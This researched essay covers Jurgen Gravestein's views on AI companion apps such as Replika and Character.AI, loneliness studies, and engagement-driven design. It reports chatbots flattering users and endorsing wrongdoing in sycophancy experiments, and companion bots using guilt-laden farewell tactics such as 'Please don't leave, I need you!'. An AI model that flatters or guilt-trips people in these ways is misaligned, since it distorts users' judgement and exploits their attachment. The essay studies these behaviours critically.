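# Jurgen Gravestein on AI companions, Replika and emotional dependence on chatbots

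## Jurgen Gravestein and the companion apps

Jurgen Gravestein, a conversation designer, works out how chatbots talk and writes the newsletter *Teaching computers how to talk*. His central claim about AI companions is that people see a personality in any product they talk to in ordinary language, and that they can build a relationship with it while knowing that it "cannot truly reciprocate". He made the claim in *Why Every UX Designer Should Study Conversation Design*, an October 2023 article in UX Magazine, which covers user experience (UX) design for digital products.

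The claim bears most directly on companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or character for a continuing relationship. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best known. Replika's founder presents her app as a remedy for loneliness, and some users credit it with helping them through hard times. Critics worry about emotional dependence, in which users rely on a chatbot for comfort or company, find it hard to cut back, and become distressed when access changes. They also object to engagement-driven design, which aims to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use a product. The two worries are connected because a company that sells monthly memberships earns more from users who stay.

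People also look for company in products that weren't built to provide it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude among the chatbots that people use for therapeutic and social support. It also describes stuffed animals from the company Curio that use a language model to talk to children as young as three.

### A practitioner's view

Gravestein knows the techniques of conversational AI well from his work on business assistants. According to the Conversation Design Institute's profile, *Jurgen Gravestein*, he was the institute's first employee and helped large companies design and deploy AI assistants. He is now a Delivery Solutions Architect at NiCE Cognigy, which sells conversational AI to businesses. In Reletter's entry for *Teaching computers how to talk*, he says he has trained more than 100 conversational AI teams and has done this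 work since 2018. Neither the profile nor the entry mentions work on a companion app.

Conversation design is the craft of deciding what a chatbot says, how it says it and what it declines to do. In *How Conversational AI Is Shaping The Future of UX*, Gravestein calls it "the art of facilitating meaningful exchange between humans and computers". He says it is difficult because people understand language intuitively while computers need structured data. If a patient types that Friday would be better for their dental appointment, a conventional chatbot has to sort that sentence into an intent (move the appointment) and an entity (Friday) before it can act. A designer has to foresee the ways people might phrase the request.

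Much of the method involves studying how people talk. The Conversation Design Institute's *Introduction to conversation design*, a title the institute also lists among Gravestein's articles, recommends an exercise in which two people sit back to back and act out a conversation between a user and an assistant. Because they cannot see each other, they rely only on their voices and fall into the habits that keep ordinary conversation going: taking turns, acknowledging and confirming what the other person said, and asking a clear next question.

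Gravestein traces the theory to the philosopher Herbert Paul Grice, whose 1975 article *Logic and Conversation* set out the cooperative principle. People in conversation generally assume that they are cooperating. They expect each other to say enough, be truthful, stay relevant and be clear, and they infer much of the meaning from how something is said. People who bring that habit to a chatbot will tend to read its replies as contributions from a partner.

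The institute's introduction also advises designers to give an assistant a persona, a consistent character and tone of voice, because this makes it "more likeable and more trustworthy". Users who feel understood trust the assistant more, and the designer gains more control over the experience. This is harmless enough for a bank's help desk, but in a product whose whole purpose is closeness, the same advice is likely to make users attached. Gravestein can contribute to the argument over companion apps as a practitioner, because he knows that designers choose to make a chatbot warm and roughly how they do it.

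He also has a professional stake in the answer. Both UX Magazine articles urge designers to take up his field, and the remedy he offers in the first, responsible choices by "people who understand people", nearly describes a conversation designer's job. He may still be right, but he says little about what such people should do when their employer earns more from lonelier customers.

### Why people bond with a chatbot

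In the 2023 article, Gravestein starts from anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to things that are not human. People see faces in the sky, and when they hear a voice, even an artificial one, they involuntarily decide within seconds whether its owner is kind, likeable or trustworthy. He concludes that a conversational product will inevitably have a personality, because "if language is the interface, a persona is implied". His example is ChatGPT, which he thinks came across as having a personality although OpenAI tried hard to give it none. He argues that some people will feel a personal connection to the persona and build a relationship with it, and he points to chatbots that imitate dead relatives and to AI doubles of influencers that fans can talk to around the clock.

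Gravestein refers to the research behind this only in general terms. Monti (2026), writing in an ethics journal, gives more detail. According to what psychologists call media equation theory, people attribute agency to technology while fully aware that it is a machine, and even those who reject anthropomorphism have applied social rules to computers "mindlessly". This is close to Gravestein's point that people become attached to chatbots even though they know what they are. Monti adds, as Gravestein does not, that the tendency varies from person to person and is stronger in lonely people than in those with good social connections.

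In *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me*, Logel (2026) describes how a co-author, Denise, spent a few weeks chatting with an AI boyfriend, Nate. Both researchers knew that a language model could not feel the affection in its messages, but they found Nate charming anyway. The writer Thea Lim, by contrast, talked with a Replika avatar for months and could never quite believe in it, according to Longreads' summary of her essay for The Walrus. So the first half of Gravestein's argument, that people hear a personality whether they want to or not, looks solid. Attachment is less certain to follow, and he claims only that people "may" experience it.

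His position is awkward for his own profession. In the later UX Magazine article, Gravestein writes that the goal is to make conversation flow as naturally as it would with a human, never to pass a system off as one. A companion app can follow that rule strictly, and its users know they are talking to software. But if people bond with a persona despite knowing what it is, as he argues, then reminding them will not do much to protect them, and the design has to protect them in some other way.

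### The essays on companionship

In that article Gravestein names AI companions, along with voice clones, as phenomena "poised to change society". Neither UX Magazine piece mentions Replika or Character.AI, and neither name appears in the titles on the front page of Gravestein's newsletter, *Teaching computers how to talk* (2025), which covers April to September of that year. The writings closest to the subject are these:

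- *Why Every UX Designer Should Study Conversation Design* (UX Magazine, 3 October 2023): why language gives every product a persona, and why users bond with it.
- *How Conversational AI Is Shaping The Future of UX* (UX Magazine, 2024): what conversation designers do, with a short look ahead to AI companions.
- *When AI Becomes Your Oracle* (7 May 2025): "On the long term effects of emotional offloading."
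- *Claude Opus' Welfare Assessment* (26 May 2025): "Could AI models be conscious?"
- *Character Training As An Alignment Technique Is Deeply Flawed* (26 June 2025): "All is not what it seems."
- *The Most Unaligned AI In The World* (17 July 2025): "Grok 4 is a deeply unsafe model."
- *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Already Here* (2025): no subtitle.

The essay of 7 May is the most obviously relevant to companion apps. Its subtitle includes the phrase "emotional offloading", which can mean taking to a chatbot feelings that one would otherwise handle alone or with other people. The subtitle doesn't reveal Gravestein's position on the practice. He does give a verdict in his titles on character training (shaping a model's personality while training it) and on Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but those subjects are only closely related to companionship.

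### How a companion app works

A new user creates a character, typically by choosing a name, an appearance and a personality, and then exchanges messages with it as in any chat app. The replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. With every message, the app usually sends the model a description of the character, facts stored from earlier conversations and the most recent part of the chat. The model writes a reply that fits all of this, so the character seems to stay the same person from one day to the next.

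Much of the sense of a relationship comes from the stored facts. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that a system with a record of someone's history and preferences feels more like a relationship because it can "get you" without an explanation, and that this deepens emotional dependence. The commentary also reports the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that better memory now matters more than better reasoning. The link to dependence is a clinical argument, not a trial result, but it is consistent with how the apps work. Because the character consists of a description, some stored text and a model, the company can also change it overnight by altering any of them.

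The user gets an unusually accommodating partner. In Logel's account, Nate replied at once, asked insightful questions, and found Denise's feelings understandable and her ideas brilliant. He never changed the subject or talked about himself. Grice describes conversation as a joint effort, but here only the user's day is ever discussed. Queen Street Medical's *Sex Machina* compares the effect to a personal fan club and calls the companion a virtual "yes man". The technical term is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant.

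Many of these apps charge for more intimacy. The Mozilla Foundation's review *Replika* (2024) describes a paid upgrade that changes the relationship status to "Romantic Partner" and unlocks new topics, voice calls and a complete change of avatar. *Sex Machina* describes apps that use pictures the user uploads to produce photographs of the user and companion together. Nate's maker sells a monthly membership and additional upgrades.

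### Replika

Replika began with people's reactions to much cruder software, as its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, explained in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She began experimenting with chatbots in 2012, when hobbyists wrote them as lists of rules. Her team built one for a bank and tested it in smaller Russian towns, where a woman who worked in a glass factory cried and told them that "no one talks to me this way". Kuyda concluded that a successful product would depend at least as much on understanding people as on the technology. She has a product to sell, but her anecdote does suggest, as one would expect from Gravestein's argument, that people could feel a bond with a chatbot well before language models made the conversation any good.

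After a friend died, Kuyda built a chatbot that simulated conversations with that friend, at first as a memorial, and the experience helped inspire Replika. The app was rather different from today's product when it opened to the public in 2017. Quartz described users who spent tens of hours answering questions about themselves so that a neural network could produce a bot that wrote as they did. Luka, the San Francisco startup behind Replika, already counted companionship among the possible uses for this digital twin. Companionship became the main use, and Replika's marketing now promises a companion that is "always on your side".

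Kuyda said in the podcast interview that most companies use conversation as a means to an end, such as resolving a complaint, whereas "we use conversational AI as the end". Unlike a help-desk chat, which is over when the customer has an answer, a chat with a companion has no set stopping point, so the company needs another measure of success. Kuyda proposed human happiness, said that Replika already measured how people felt after conversations, and hoped to train its models on such measurements. But these measurements capture a user's mood after a chat, and a user could score well on them while becoming dependent over a period of months.

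Kuyda described a broad audience. The largest group was aged 18 to 25, but Replika also had many users in their sixties and seventies, including widowers, as well as carers, people with disabilities, and gay people who could not come out where they lived. Perhaps 40 per cent wanted a romantic partner, which she said had surprised the company. *I exist solely for you, remember?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) cites an earlier study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, which found that about half of users were in romantic relationships with their Replika. Romance was therefore a main use of the app when Luka restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, which outraged some of its most devoted users.

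Longreads reports that Replika had 35 million users as of November 2025, though that total probably includes many people who signed up and later stopped using it. The Harvard Gazette reports that Replika and its competitor Chai have "millions of active users", which is less precise but more useful for judging how many people have a continuing relationship with the app. Mozilla's 2024 review names Luka, Inc. as the company behind Replika.

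### Character.AI

Replika gives each user one companion to shape over time, while Character.AI offers a vast number of characters, many of them written by other users. UnHerd mentions fantasy personas and historical figures. A user can talk to several characters in an evening or return to the same one for months.

The difference affects who designs the conversations. Luka decides how every Replika talks, apart from the choices it leaves to the user. On Character.AI, an amateur who writes a character decides much of its persona, while the company controls the underlying model and the limits on what any character may say. Gravestein's call for designers who understand people is harder to apply here, because the person writing a jealous boyfriend may be a teenager who has never heard of conversation design. Character.AI therefore has to rely more on its own limits.

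Even so, researchers tend to group the two products together. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) class Replika, Chai and Character.AI as companion apps, and note that many such apps have session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms. UnHerd reports that parents in the United States are suing Character.AI, and includes their suits among the cases in which AI companions are accused of harming people offline.

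## Loneliness and emotional dependence

On 24 March 2025 Gravestein published the essay *AI Is Not Your Friend*, subtitled "Your computer does not care about you." Six weeks later he published *When AI Becomes Your Oracle*, about the long-term effects of emotional offloading. The fact that a computer does not care about its users does not by itself show how emotional offloading affects them over time.

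Gravestein explicitly claims only that the computer doesn't care. To conclude that a lonely person ends up worse off, a critic must also claim at least that the comfort wears off or that it takes the place of other people. Critics of companion apps often make all three claims together, but each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs considerably.

### Whether a chatbot can care

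Hardly anyone who studies these apps disputes Gravestein's subtitle. Even *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), whose results favour the apps, calls the systems "truly incapable of feeling real emotions, concern, or caring". It also quotes Replika's listing in Apple's app store, which promised that the app "genuinely cares about you". Gravestein's point may be obvious to an engineer, but it contradicts what the company told its customers.

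Many people who grow attached to an AI companion know that it isn't human. "We're lonely, not stupid," says Kay in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). Hadero (2024) reported for the Associated Press on Derek Carrier, a 39-year-old from Michigan with a genetic disorder that makes dating hard. Carrier tried the companion app Paradot and had a "ton" of romantic feelings for a girlfriend he knew to be an illusion. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Its participants formed deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities. They liked it partly because, unlike a human friend, it was available at every hour and had unlimited patience.

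Friendship, on most accounts, needs two parties who care about each other, so it probably matters that the software doesn't care, even if users already know this. Philosopher Grace Helton's guest essay *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026), which has almost the same title as Gravestein's, discusses people who treat the chatbot as a friend or partner, such as Ayrin, who fell in love with a ChatGPT "boyfriend".

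In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared an empathetic companion they had designed with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple program that could do only basic tasks. They wanted to know whether people felt less lonely because the chatbot conversed competently or because it made them feel heard, that is, understood and listened to with attention and respect. Both helped, but feeling heard mattered more. Feeling heard is a perception, which software can evidently produce without having any empathy.

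Gravestein is right that the computer doesn't care, but that doesn't make the comfort fake. The user loses whatever a caring person would do beyond the conversation, as when a friend who hasn't seen them for a fortnight may turn up at the door. A companion app will send a message if somebody at the company programmed it to, and the company may have its own reasons for wanting a reply.

### How long the comfort lasts

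Psychologists define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. Early research on Replika couldn't show whether the app narrowed that gap. One survey found that students who used it were lonelier than the average student and also felt well supported by it. This is consistent with the app helping them, but also with lonely students seeking it out.

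De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with preregistered experiments. In the first, they measured people's loneliness before and after a single session. Some participants talked to an AI companion, some to another person, and some to an AI companion that the researchers passed off as human. Others watched online videos or did nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Participants had expected the companion to help less than it did.

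The researchers then followed people for seven days, with a control group, and the companion kept reducing loneliness throughout the week. They had some reason to expect the effect to fade, because in an earlier study of a cruder chatbot, people enjoyed it less and found it more predictable over time. A final experiment measured loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking about it beforehand had influenced the answers, and the benefit remained.

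That is fairly strong evidence that the comfort is not just novelty. But it covers only a week, and matching one conversation with a person is far from matching a friendship.

Longer studies are less encouraging. *AI Companion Apps, Loneliness, and the Way Back to Humans* describes an experiment in which nearly 300 first-year university students spent two weeks either chatting daily with a supportive AI, texting daily with a randomly chosen person, or writing a one-sentence journal each day. Those who chatted with the AI felt as close to it as the texting group did to their human partners. Chou, a consultant on game-like design, nonetheless concludes that companion apps "relieve loneliness for minutes, then stall". His reading deserves some caution because he also recommends his own design patterns, but the experiment at least compares the chatbot with human contact, which critics fear it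 will replace.

In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. According to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, voice mode reduced loneliness and emotional dependence, though the advantage shrank with heavier use. Across the whole trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

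Participants largely chose how long to talk, so the random assignment doesn't establish what caused that last finding. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier participants may have talked more, and quite possibly both happened.

For *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use did. Some users seemed to gain social confidence while others risked deeper isolation, which suggests that an average would hide important differences and that whether any benefit lasts may depend on the user. A survey taken at one time can't establish cause and effect, but the results make a simple rule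 about hours of use look doubtful.

### When the company changes the companion

Users can also lose the comfort of a chatbot when its maker changes it. In February 2023 Luka stopped Replika from taking part in erotic or sexual conversations. Lifeboat Foundation's *Replika’s chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn’t trust companies with their feelings* (2023) notes that Replika had allowed such conversations for years. The avatars, names and chat windows remained, but the characters no longer responded as they used to. Users complained that the company had "lobotomized" them, a word PC Gamer used in the subheading of its *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic* story.

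Some users were so distraught that moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources, Longreads reports. One user who spoke about her attachment was a Norwegian woman in her fifties, whose companion, Max, had helped her with lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks. She had experimented with erotic role-play with him and had "married" him by changing his status from boyfriend to husband and buying a ring in the app's store. For her, the sexual feature was one part of a relationship that also served partly as therapy.

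Travis Butterworth, who owns a leather shop in Denver, thought of his Replika, Lily Rose, as his wife. UnHerd (2023) quotes him calling her "a shell of her former self" and adding, "What breaks my heart is that she knows it." Butterworth surely knew that Replika was software, but he still grieved on behalf of a character he imagined to be aware of its own decline.

In March, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had signed up before 1 February, and Butterworth was overjoyed. New customers did not get the feature. The distinction makes sense only if existing users had lost something newcomers never had, so the company was in effect conceding that loss.

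This distress when access changes is the kind of emotional dependence that matters for design. It is hard to say how common it was, because journalists found these users through forums where the most attached people gather, and people who deleted the app and weren't upset had no reason to post. But the reaction wasn't limited to Replika or to sex. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, a man whom Scientific American calls Mike lost a companion named Anne. "I hope she can come back," he told Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University.

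Luka altered a great many relationships at once with one business decision, and no user had any say in it beforehand. That makes it different from losing a human partner, which can also happen without warning. Even a companion that truly cared about Butterworth couldn't have resisted the update, so for him, whether the software cared mattered less than whether the people running the company did.

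### Whether it takes the place of people

The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* warns that companions may displace friendships and romances as they get better at relieving loneliness. It is hard to hold that worry and also claim that the comfort doesn't last, unless the two views are about different users or different times. If the comfort wears off within minutes, a lonely person still has every reason to look for company, whereas a companion that works might keep them at home.

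The psychologist Paul Bloom takes seriously the possibility that AI companions will relieve loneliness. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, Bloom (2025) argues that the discomfort of loneliness is useful because it pushes people to seek company and mend their relationships, much as hunger pushes them to eat. Someone who can relieve that discomfort on demand may never do either. Yet Bloom has also co-written a paper in praise of empathic AI, and he argues for offering companions to people who are truly isolated. These positions are consistent because the discomfort is only useful to someone who can act on it, and an 85-year-old widower who has outlived his friends may have nobody to seek out. Bloom accepts that the machine doesn't care, but he denies that this makes its comfort worthless. He shares the critics' concern about companions displacing human relationships,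 except in the case of people who have no such relationships to lose.

Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, goes further and argues that companions can serve an important need and that virtual relationships deserve less stigma, according to Every's *Artificial Intimacy*. She is mainly answering the concern that companions displace human relationships, and users' stories give her argument some support. People with chronic illnesses told Every that they could talk about what they were going through without burdening friends or family. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* describes a woman whose husband is dying of multiple sclerosis and who turns to her Replika for the sex they can no longer have. In her case, the app isn't competing with a better relationship that she could readily have.

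Another woman in the same article uses her robot boyfriend to cope with a real one who is verbally abusive. She might be better off leaving him, and a companion that helps her cope could make it easier for her to stay. Kuyda's defence doesn't really deal with this kind of case. Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend* credits Kuyda with one of the largest collections of conversations that make people feel better, and this woman's conversations might well belong in it. Another Replika user described worried relatives staging an emergency intervention.

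Kaj Sotala's post on the forum LessWrong, *In defense of chatbot romance*, also disputes the displacement claim. One commenter on the post imagined companions that would by default encourage users to pursue human romance and help them succeed at it. The technology allows this, but a company might not build it, because a user who takes the advice and meets someone may well cancel the subscription.

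How often displacement happens now is uncertain, but the available figures don't suggest a mass withdrawal from human company. Axios cites a survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 in the United States and Britain had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and that was the highest share in any age group. Helton cites a more alarming figure, that 20 per cent of high school students had used AI romantically or knew someone who had, but many of those students could know the same user.

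It matters more when people use the chatbot and what they would otherwise be doing. Participants in the research for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* repeatedly said they used it "when I'm alone." They chatted late at night, in the gap after a work meeting, before a date, or when they couldn't sleep. A chatbot used at three in the morning takes little time away from friends. But some participants valued it as a refuge from the demands of other people, and for them the chatbot replacing friends is a more serious possibility. If it did, they would lose more than company, because friends also pass on news, habits and introductions from people one has never met. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* draws on the sociologist Nicholas Christakis for this point and suggests that chatbots will increasingly become part of people's social networks.

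Dependence does not always begin with loneliness. Someone might ask ChatGPT for help with an email to a difficult manager, mention how upsetting the manager is, like the answer, and come back the next evening just to talk about the manager. Colleagues often become friends in a similar way. The interviewees in *She's Like a Person but Better* used Replika, a companion app, as a writing assistant and ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, as an emotional confidant.

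The four-week trial also found that, among heavy users, people who used ChatGPT for non-personal tasks reported more emotional dependence than those who used it socially. A comment piece in UnHerd stresses this finding and attributes it to cognitive offloading, the habit of handing one's thinking to a machine. That explanation goes beyond what the trial tested. But if it is even partly right, people who go to a chatbot for answers can come to rely on its reassurance without wanting a companion, and warnings addressed to lonely people on companion apps would miss them.

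## Manipulation and design for engagement

A chatbot can be reassuring without being manipulative, though critics of companion apps often conflate the two. Manipulation here means influencing people by bypassing their judgement, for instance through guilt or a false claim, in a way they would object to if they saw how it worked. Persuasion relies on reasons or appeals that people can recognise and reject. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) points out that people recognise a billboard or a used-car salesman's pitch as an attempt to get their money, and can walk away. They are less guarded when the pitch plays on their own fears and vanities and sounds like a friend talking.

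Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that her sister forgot her birthday, that she has sent the sister a furious message, and that she is going to bed. "What a rotten day, sleep well" is warm and asks nothing of her. "You may regret that message, so it might be worth ringing her tomorrow" is persuasion, because she can weigh the reason and ignore it. "You were completely right and she doesn't deserve you" is sycophancy, since the chatbot has heard only one side. "You're leaving me too? I'll just lie here in the dark until you're back" is manipulation, because it works only if she feels guilty about a harm that doesn't exist.

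Legal definitions can require more than this. In a Google DeepMind paper on persuasive AI, El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote draft European Union wording about decisions a person "would not have otherwise taken", which applies only where significant harm follows or is likely to. A single guilt-tripping message at goodnight is unlikely to meet that test, but a year of such messages might.

Manipulation in the everyday sense doesn't have to be planned. In UnHerd, Carl Miller compares AI companions with the recommendation algorithms of YouTube and Facebook, which nobody built to divide people but which learned what kept them watching. The analogy suggests that a company could end up with a manipulative product that none of its designers wanted, though it isn't evidence of how any particular companion app was made.

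### Gravestein on attention and profit

Gravestein's 2023 article explains why users bond with a conversational product but barely addresses who makes money from the bond. The titles of his 2025 essays are more relevant to that question, mostly because they criticize large AI companies.

On 6 January 2025 Gravestein published *Corporate Simulacra*, subtitled "Meta's biggest PR disaster of 2025." Two days earlier Fortune (2025) had reported that Meta was deleting AI-generated accounts after a backlash, which is very probably the disaster he meant. When people questioned the accounts, one generated a confession to "emotional manipulation" for profit and to using the tactics of cult leaders. The confession is poor evidence, because a language model that tends to agree with its user will readily generate one when accused, and it is unlikely to have any information about Meta's plans.

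Gravestein's *Missionaries vs. Mercenaries*, published on 10 July, has the subtitle "OpenAI needs to become the next Meta." This seems to be about business, but it isn't clear from the subtitle whether he was recommending the change or dreading it. A week later he published *The Most Unaligned AI In The World*, but neither its title nor its subtitle mentions Ani and Valentin, the flirtatious characters that xAI offers through Grok. Julie Carpenter, who studies how people relate to robots and AI, told the New York Post that the two characters were built "for engagement and retention" and mimicked human vulnerabilities to keep people talking. Her comment is an outside expert's interpretation of the product, not evidence of what xAI intended.

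Gravestein's *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Already Here*, published on 27 August, takes its key phrase from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Simon Willison (2025) had quoted the relevant passage on his blog six days earlier. Suleyman wants developers to build AI that never claims to have feelings such as guilt or jealousy, and that doesn't "trigger human empathy circuits by claiming it suffers". He describes seemingly conscious AI as a dangerous turn still to come, whereas Gravestein says in his title that it has already arrived.

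Gravestein's 2023 argument suggests that Suleyman's remedy would be hard to carry out. If ordinary language is enough to imply a persona, deleting "I feel" from a chatbot's vocabulary will leave much of the persona in place. Francesca Rossi makes a similar point in IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*: designers may add natural language, memory and empathy for good practical reasons, but the combination still seems conscious. The IBM article adds that human-like interaction tends to keep people coming back. A company that measures success by engagement therefore has a reason not to remove the appearance of consciousness.

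None of Gravestein's titles from January to September 2025 mentions flattery, the subject of some of the best experiments in this area. The case that the business model itself produces manipulative chatbots must rest largely on other people's work.

### From revenue to flattery

The argument is that a companion company earns money only while people keep using its app, so it adjusts the app according to what users reward. Users reward agreeable replies and respond to clingy ones. The app therefore produces more of both, and people find it harder to leave.

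Freethought Blogs' *The danger of the increasing use of AI companions* (2026) puts the price of AI companions at 15 to 40 dollars a month, with extra charges for content, video, outfits and accessories. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that such products turn intimacy into a commodity. According to The Economist, Character.AI had 20 million monthly users, and Google hired away its founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

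A flat subscription, however, doesn't directly reward long conversations. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so the ideal subscriber chats a little and never cancels. Paid extras do reward longer use, because each further conversation is another chance to sell an outfit. The company has an incentive to keep its customers either way, but its incentive to keep them talking for longer depends on what it charges for.

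Training general assistants partly on people's ratings is standard practice. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, explains that this makes a chatbot more likely to write the kind of reply that earned a thumbs-up. Accurate and helpful answers earn good ratings, but so does flattery, and the model learns to produce both. There is less evidence that companion apps are trained this way. In 2023, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, hoped to train its models on users' moods but had not yet done so.

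Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how much flattery this process produces and how it affects people. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model, they calculated what share of the replies that took a clear side explicitly endorsed what the user had done. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 per cent more than human advisers did.

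The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as deception or self-harm, and there the endorsement rate was 47 per cent. That is still high for conduct a sensible friend would question, but it sounds worse than it is because a typical model took a clear side on only about 1,400 of the statements.

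Two preregistered experiments then tested the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel and imagined being the person most people would blame. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the majority. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

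After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 62 and 28 per cent, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person, which may partly explain the effects.

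In both experiments, participants rated the replies of the model that had misled them 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy, since it brings people back and the good ratings are used in further training.

In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, and the effects held in both styles. This complicates Gravestein's account, because although a persona may well explain why people grow attached to a chatbot, flattery seems to work on them even when the chatbot has little persona.

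The experiments measured what people intended to do after one short exchange, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or came back. Eisikovits and Turner describe some evidence from real customers in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's older model with GPT-5. Many subscribers had become attached to the old model's enthusiastic agreement and complained so loudly that Sam Altman admitted the company had botched the launch. OpenAI then gave them the old model back. Users rewarded agreeableness and the company responded, much as the argument predicts, even though OpenAI had built ChatGPT as a general assistant and hadn't set out to sell companionship.

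The psychologist Luc LaFreniere also told Axios in *AI sycophancy* (2025) that sycophantic behaviour can shatter users' sense that a chatbot has empathy, because it reveals that they are talking to a machine. A company that tuned its chatbot only for compliments would presumably lose users eventually, so the market sets some limit on flattery. But that limit applies only once users notice the flattery, which may already have distorted their judgement by then.

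### What happens when users say goodbye

The evidence for clinging replies comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, in which De Freitas and colleagues studied the moment when a user says goodbye. According to the Harvard Gazette, between 11 and 20 per cent of users said an explicit farewell, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did so after a long conversation. A farewell is useful to the company because it shows that the user is about to leave while they are still in the chat.

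The researchers analysed conversations from six popular companion platforms, Replika and Chai among them. In more than 37 per cent of the conversations where a user announced they were leaving, the chatbot responded with at least one of six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was going too soon
- dangling a reward, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken
- implying that the user's departure would hurt it, as in "Please don't leave, I need you!"
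- pressing the user with questions about where they were going
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- writing as though the user needed permission to leave, in one case by describing how the character grabbed them by the arm

Some of these are worse than others. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?", and a chatbot that ignores a farewell could just be a poor chatbot, so on a strict definition of manipulation the share would be somewhat lower than 37 per cent. The clearest case of manipulation is a chatbot pleading that it needs the user, because it invents an injury to make the user feel responsible. This is also exactly what Suleyman wanted developers to rule out, so on this narrow point Gravestein was right that seemingly conscious AI had already arrived.

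In experiments, each of the six tactics made people stay longer and write more after saying goodbye than people in control conditions. The largest increase was 14-fold, but people normally write very little after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple may amount to a few messages. De Freitas stressed that the tactics worked on members of the general population after only five minutes of chat, without months to grow attached to the character.

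People who stayed longer weren't necessarily enjoying themselves. Some participants felt angry, guilty or creeped out by the more aggressive replies. De Freitas warned companies that some of the tactics could drive away customers, damage their reputation or expose them to legal liability. Keeping someone in a subscription app for a few extra minutes is bad business if it leads them to cancel later.

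There is good evidence that companies depend on keeping their users, that users reward flattery, and that clinging replies delay people who are trying to leave. The link between the business model and the clinging is still an inference. Lachman calls the manipulation deliberate, but the farewell study examined what the chatbots wrote, not how they were trained. The pleading could come from tuning for engagement, but it could equally come from a character description or from the many romantic stories in which one character begs another to stay. The study also did not follow people for long enough to show that delayed goodbyes lead to lasting dependence. One of the six companies used none of the tactics, so a company can evidently sell companionship without them. The other five could have noticed what their chatbots were writing and stopped it.

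### What users knowingly choose

Companies can reply that customers want an agreeable companion and know what they're buying. In *AI Companions*, the veteran usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2023) wrote that people like an AI friend because it is kind, agreeable, non-judgmental and always there. He thought these qualities would make companions a killer app, but he also called them a possible "Faustian bargain" because they can be addictive. One person Axios interviewed wasn't surprised that people want flattery, since anyone who posts online risks being judged for it.

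This argument has considerable merit. People pay for pleasant company in other settings, and nobody accuses a hairdresser of manipulation for taking a customer's side in a family argument. A pleasing reply does no harm to someone who wants cheering up and doesn't plan to act on it. The subscribers who demanded their old ChatGPT back had used both versions and knew which they preferred.

But a user's choice to have a companion justifies less than the companies need it to. Someone who signs up for a kind companion hasn't agreed to be made to feel guilty for going to bed. Sycophancy is a harder problem, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues thought the flattering advice was better. People can knowingly choose a chatbot that flatters them for comfort, but they can't knowingly choose one that flatters them for advice if they mistake the flattery for good judgement. The same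 chatbot often provides both comfort and advice in a single evening.

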